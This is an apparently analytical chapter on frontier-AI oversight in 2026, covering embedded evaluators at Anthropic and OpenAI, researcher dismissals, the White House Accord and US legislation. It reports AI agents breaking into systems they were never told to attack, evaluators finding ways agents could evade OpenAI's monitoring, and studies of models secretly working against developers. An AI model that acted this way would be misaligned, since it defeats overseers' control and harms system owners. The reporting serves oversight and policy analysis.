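AI companies had already tried embedding outside evaluators on a small scale. METR's *Updates* records that a METR staff member spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring to look for weaknesses. OpenAI allowed a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person, who had an escort on site and used an OpenAI device that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. So the idea was available when company leaders needed a public response to the summer's break-ins, as Cohen and colleagues' garbage can model would predict.

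On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic could begin only the first of these on its own, and it promised to do so. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also embed evaluators, with what he called "employee-like access".

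Publication was harder to agree on. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The fear was reasonable, since a method that greatly speeds up a company's research matters to its competitors as well as to a risk assessment. METR had also had two security incidents that year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, but METR believed that no sensitive information was lost in either incident. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about any redactions and limits on access.

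Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day, 33 days after Amodei's essay. Six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators:

1. **Narrow investigations.** Evaluators study a specific question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report on these terms.
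2. **More information.** Evaluators can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
3. **Access similar to an employee's.** The publication rights are similar to those at the second level. METR is the only evaluator with this access.

The first level leaves the company with much the same control over publication as OpenAI's 2025 contracts did. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

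OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe their assignments:

- **Apollo Research** will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether demanding tests bring it out, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
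- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest reinforcement-learning run. The two also plan a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.

OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September.

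### How the terms differ

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is the easiest to compare with Anthropic's arrangement with METR, because Apollo published many of its terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Duration | Reuters gave no end date | Four months |
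| Choice of assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Payment | None for risk assessments, though METR accepts access and tokens | OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to offer payment to all outside assessors |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff, with OpenAI involved before substantive talks with anyone else |
| Publication | METR needs no approval | Two reports |
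| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Contesting a redaction | METR can question it publicly without revealing the contents | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions |

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI if the engineer is mistaken, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation when the engineer is right.

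Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that embedded evaluations had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. He was right about the pledge, because an employee can normally talk to a colleague without asking the company to join in.

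Accounts of Anthropic's limits also differ. According to Reuters' longer report, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. A shorter version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists customer data, privileged information and some architectural details as grounds for redaction. The difference matters because METR can describe how a redaction weakens its published evidence but cannot assess evidence it has never seen.

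### The bank examiner

Amodei had used a different comparison a few months earlier. In June he called for mandatory testing by outsiders and a government agency that could block dangerous models, and cited the inspection of aircraft before they enter service, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Bank supervision is a better model for risks that arise during training, because examiners keep watching a business as it changes. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic itself drew this comparison in October. But a resident examiner at a large American bank has several things that METR's staff at Anthropic lack, or have only in part:

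- **Legal authority.** Federal law entitles examiners to inspect all of a national bank's affairs. METR is inside Anthropic because the company agreed to it.
- **Secure funding.** The main regulator of national banks collects fees that the banks must pay whatever its examiners find. METR comes closest to an examiner here, because it relies on donations and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's *Featured Research* confirms that it takes no payment for risk assessments, though companies provide free access and tokens, the units in which they measure use of a model.
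- **Numbers.** The largest banks have whole teams of resident examiners, compared with METR's six people.
- **Power to compel.** Examiners can question bank officers under oath, and their agency can order a bank to change its conduct. METR can only report what it finds.

METR's main advantage over a bank examiner is its right to publish, since examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential. Those reports still reach an agency that can act on them, but when a company redacts an embedded evaluator's finding, the company may remain the only party able to act on it. OpenAI, for example, received a full 61-page report on the summer pilot, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. METR can now challenge redactions at Anthropic, which is a considerable improvement.

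Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thought a small team with an employee's access would spend most of its time reading and still leave some important material unreviewed. More staff would help, but even large teams have gaps. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that JPMorgan Chase had about 110 resident examiners, but none worked in the offices of the unit that had just lost money on trades in London. The losses eventually reached about $6 billion.

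Krell still preferred the arrangement to having no evaluators. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, another security company, called it the best news he had seen all week and hoped other developers would copy it. The practical argument for voluntary access is speed. Anthropic had evaluators in its offices within five weeks of promising them, and legislation would have taken much longer, but that speed justifies having six people only as a start.

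### The dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes the company's first explanation, that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

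On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, warning that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally and without details, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints. Balesni said the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking OpenAI's intellectual property, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

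OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it remained committed to embedded assessors. Financial Express reproduces the statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share. For evaluators, the effect on other employees may matter more than OpenAI's motive. Staff who do not know which conversations could get them fired will probably say less, even to an evaluator their employer has invited in.

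Korbak had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the company signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later. After reading the terms, Korbak described Altman's pledge as an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

### What the evaluators have reported

The most detailed findings come from the summer pilot, which was separate from the autumn agreements. METR and Redwood found several ways agents could have evaded OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified this.

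On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. Without that help, the rate would have been about

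2 − 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

times the old one. Employees using the newest internal model thought they were working up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's central estimate supports her view, but the lower part of its range does not. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so other researchers cannot easily settle the question.

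Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, and promised a report on where Anthropic stood relative to its policy. His reason is plausible. A regulator might also have kept the evidence secret, but it could have read the full version and decided for itself whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

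### Bills that could give evaluators a legal role

State legislators have proposed parts of a legal framework. California's SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would gain some protection against lawsuits over harm those models caused. That protection would give companies a reason to accept outside scrutiny, but they might look for the least demanding certifier.

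AB 1405, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and allow the public to report misconduct by them. Under the original versions of both bills, a company could still refuse to let an evaluator in.

Anthropic supported transparency bills including Illinois' SB 315, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, according to The Decoder. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted qualified outsiders to test every developer's models for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse.

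In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents and its staff to testify under oath, which no embedded evaluator can do. But a lawsuit can take years and usually begins after the harm has occurred.

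## The US federal response, 2023 to 2026

The US government has set up oversight of frontier AI twice in a little over three years. In 2023 President Biden's administration collected promises from companies, required developers to report their largest training runs, and created an institute to test models. President Trump revoked the reporting rule when he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute continued under a new name. In 2026, as models became able to carry out cyberattacks by themselves, his administration introduced a voluntary review of new models, reached a one-page accord with six companies, and formed a task force. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models.

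### Promises, reports and a measurement agency

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. They promised to test models before release with help from outside specialists, protect model weights from theft, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The other five covered sharing information about risks, making it easier for outsiders to report flaws, marking AI-generated content, studying social harms, and using AI on problems such as cancer. Eight more companies signed that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, when the White House (2024) called the promises "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

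The promises came with no system for checking them, so researchers tried to do it from outside. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, wrote a detailed scoring guide for the eight promises and applied it to what each of the 16 companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about

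(16 × 17) ÷ 5 ≈ 54 per cent.

Like SaferAI's grades for the safety frameworks, these scores cover only what companies disclosed. But a promise that nobody outside the company can check does little for the public, and the study recommended that companies disclose, in a form that others can verify, how they keep their commitments.

Promises also gave the government no right to information. Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, mostly instructed federal agencies, but one part applied to developers. That part relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industrial supplies to the military. The Act also lets the government demand information from industry. Officials used this power to make developers tell the Commerce Department about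 any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, how they were protecting the model, and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the reporting threshold was a thousand times lower.

Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10²⁰ calculations a second. At exactly that speed, a cluster would reach the main limit for a training run in

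10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about eleven and a half days.

Officials could use the Defense Production Act, a law about military supplies, to require reports from AI developers, but the act gave them no standard for judging a model and no procedure for stopping an unsafe release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

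The US AI Safety Institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the country's measurement standards and writes voluntary technical guidance. NIST is not a regulator, so companies had little to fear from letting it see their models. But measurement agencies usually work with well-defined quantities, and there was no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is.

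In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested two of these models that year. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer.

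### What survived in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. In a later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The companies' promises were separate from Biden's order and, by their own terms, were to last until regulation covered the same issues, so the revocation did not cancel them.

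The institute also survived. It regulated no one, so an administration opposed to regulation had little reason to close it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new description focused on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the assessment of foreign models, and that September it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI remained part of NIST and continued to arrange voluntary tests with companies.

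### A 30-day look at new models

In May 2026 Trump cancelled an order on frontier models that he was about to issue because it could have hurt American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). He signed a milder version on 2 June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had called for 90 days of access to advanced models before publication.

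The text of the June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a process with these parts:

1. Several agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting others, which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building falls into this category.
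3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences early.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval. The order's legal basis is the president's authority over federal agencies. So in mid-2026, government testing before release depended on developers' consent, both through NIST and in the new process.

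The NSA knows far more about breaking into computers than NIST does, so it is a sensible judge of cyber abilities. But the order leaves out the other dangers that developers test for. A model that was bad at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model. The NSA and the Pentagon are also customers of the developers. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national-security agencies to work with industry to make the best models widely available to their staff. Officials reviewing a model may therefore work for agencies that want to use it.

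The Congressional Research Service also found that the order set no threshold for a covered model and provided no new money, and that some developers might decline to take part. The Treasury was to lead a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, but it had not specifically asked Congress to fund one for the following year.

The administration also sometimes acted without developers' consent. According to the same analysis, it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, though the analysis does not name the legal power involved. Developers deciding whether to volunteer a model for review had to consider that the government might require another suspension.

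Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the June order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026). This was largely true of the testing of new models, although NIST had never quite stopped it, but not of the compulsory reports on training runs, which were not reinstated.

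### One page and six companies

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents came to light over the following weeks. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (better known as xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has two pages, one of which is for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which the law firm Arnold & Porter lists in Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026):

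- **Monitoring** of what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. This includes making sure that they do not break into other systems.
- **An internal team** that checks whether the monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
- **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** that makes the same check.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of them.

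This resembles how large American companies control their accounts. Managers keep the books, internal auditors check them, an outside firm checks them again, and a board committee oversees the process. DiMaggio and Powell would expect officials and executives to choose such a respected model. But financial auditors apply detailed accounting standards, and since 2002 a national board has inspected the firms that audit listed companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and write the standards themselves.

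The Accord improves on the 2023 promises in some ways. Those promises focused on testing a model before release, while the new controls also apply during training, when much of the summer's trouble began. The board committee makes someone senior responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. But none of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, although public reports were one of the eight promises in 2023.

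Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord could still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter explain that regulators or private parties could sue a company for deceptive practices if it broke a public commitment, and that securities regulators could act if a listed company misled investors. Customers may also write the four layers into contracts, and courts may come to treat them as the ordinary standard of care. The Accord says it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

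### Renaming the subject

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," he said that morning, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order created no duties for companies and no penalties. On 8 October he wrote that the White House regarded people who used the old term as "THE ENEMY", but again named no penalty.

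Specialists had used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that would exceed human abilities in practically every field. Under Trump's order, federal correspondence uses the new term "super intelligence" for whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, such as a spam filter. This could cause confusion in Congress, where some members want to ban superintelligence in the older sense.

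The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new legal definition. The order did not require anyone to publish the proposal, and only Congress can change the statute. A broader or narrower definition would change which products fall under every law that refers to it, so this provision may matter more than the new name.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump had said in September that he would create an AI force modelled on the Space Force. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers, operators of critical infrastructure and religious organisations. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*,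 adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to its members, but most accounts name only four leaders:

| Leader and post | What the agency brings | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | Coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which decides which models are covered under the June order | Has no general authority over American companies |
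| Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Can investigate companies and sue them for deceiving customers | Usually acts after the harm, and does not test models |
| Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer | Runs military research and represents a very large customer | Wants new models quickly |
| Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management | Can speed up hiring, and had orders from June to recruit more cybersecurity specialists | Has no expertise in testing AI |

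The Space Force is an armed service with its own personnel, and Congress created it by law and funds it. Accounts of the new force's launch mention no budget, no technical staff and no powers beyond those its members already have. None of its four leaders is from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, although CAISI has been testing models for longer than any other federal office.

AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that Clayton has no background in the technology industry. He was a Wall Street lawyer who later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. That experience may be useful, because the Accord depends on outside audits and board committees, which the commission supervises for listed companies. Michael and Kupor have worked in technology, Michael at Uber and Kupor at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

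The group had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. Counting from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters' reporting, adds that the group will examine how companies report AI break-ins and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under existing authorities. The wording suggests that the White House did not intend to ask Congress for new authorities.

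### A task force inside a task force

The Justice Department has many of the powers that Clayton's group lacks. On 13 October Attorney General Todd Blanche set up a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate the department's AI cases and act as its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The department announced the task force on 5 November. According to ExecutiveGov, it includes representatives from the FBI and five of the department's divisions.

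The new body also took over the staff and open cases of an older task force, which Trump had told the department to form in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that task force on 9 January 2026. A team that began by protecting AI companies from state rules is now part of a body that is supposed to prosecute the misuse of AI, recommend enforcement priorities and write guidance on how companies should control their systems. The two jobs don't strictly conflict, but a company that asks the department what controls it expects may hear from lawyers who are also trying to overturn a state law requiring such controls.

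If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle. They can skip this in an emergency, and the memo says notification should not slow cases down. According to the National Law Review, notification naturally tends to slow them, and it gives defence lawyers another office to approach.

Computer-crime law fits the summer's incidents poorly, though it works well for a criminal who uses an AI agent to rob a bank. The main federal statute generally requires that somebody knowingly or intentionally entered a computer without permission. At OpenAI and Anthropic, agents broke into systems that nobody at either company had told them to attack. Prosecutors could look for recklessness or a false statement to investors, but they would be adapting laws about human intruders to break-ins that no human intended.

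### Congress after the November elections

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House of Representatives by 17 September, but none had reached the floor. One of the leading bills on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July with other members of both parties. Its requirements increase with the size of the developer and include risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in the order Trump revoked.

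Its most disputed clause would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If federal law required one audit a year, for example, the July version would probably have stopped a state from requiring two. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewrite in which federal law sets only a minimum, so the state could require the second audit. She had not yet released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA had estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

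The rewrite followed elections on 3 November in which Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their choice (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

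Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone votes and every Democrat supports the bill, its sponsors would need

290 − 259 = 31

Republicans in the House and

67 − 56 = 11

in the Senate. Even getting an ordinary bill past a filibuster would take four Republican senators. The Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own territory.

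### Being first, self-policing and ordinary policy

The administration argues that losing the lead in AI would be more dangerous than moving quickly. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal*. He argued that a country in the lead can better handle whatever dangers appear, particularly those from its adversaries. If a hostile government had the best hacking model first, American hospitals and power companies would have to defend themselves with a weaker one. Trump adds that ordinary law enforcement can deal with people who misuse the technology.

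The argument is stronger against stopping research than against testing. If the American lead were six months, a 90-day review would use up half of it and a 30-day review a sixth, but only if all work stopped during the review. A developer can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one, so the review should shorten the lead by much less, though the company loses sales. Relying on law enforcement also assumes that there is a person to arrest.

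Critics think the Accord leaves companies to oversee themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the Associated Press (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026) that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, who had signed the Accord, showed why Congress had to pass laws. The scandal concerned foreign spying and chip sales, so it is weak evidence about how well companies test their models. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, made the better argument that as models become more powerful, it gets harder to understand why they do what they do, and so harder to oversee them.

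The record of the 2023 promises also supports the critics, especially on protecting model weights. The Accord's outside auditors could correct this, but only if someone other than the company sees their findings. But a law would not be enough without staff who understand the models, and the government has few.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists associated with Princeton, reject the idea that AI calls for emergency powers. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written before the June order, they call a government measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has been shown, burdens companies rather than the criminals who misuse their products, and bypasses the normal process of making law. They use the Defense Production Act as an example of a tempting shortcut. Voluntary testing before release is low on their scale, and they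 think it could give defenders useful time.

Their alternative is to make society more resilient to attacks from any source. They recommend paying specialists to find flaws in the systems of schools and hospitals, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They argue that controls on AI models depend on a single barrier that rivals can get around within months. They point out that the Internet survived its early worms mainly because people improved software and repaired flaws faster, without restricting access to computers.

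This is a good answer to criminals with AI tools, but a less complete one to the summer's break-ins. The companies running the agents were directly responsible for those, so rules for these companies would not have shifted the burden onto bystanders. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the federal government is bad at the ordinary work they recommend, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. The June order includes some of that work, including the clearinghouse for software flaws and help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but no new money.
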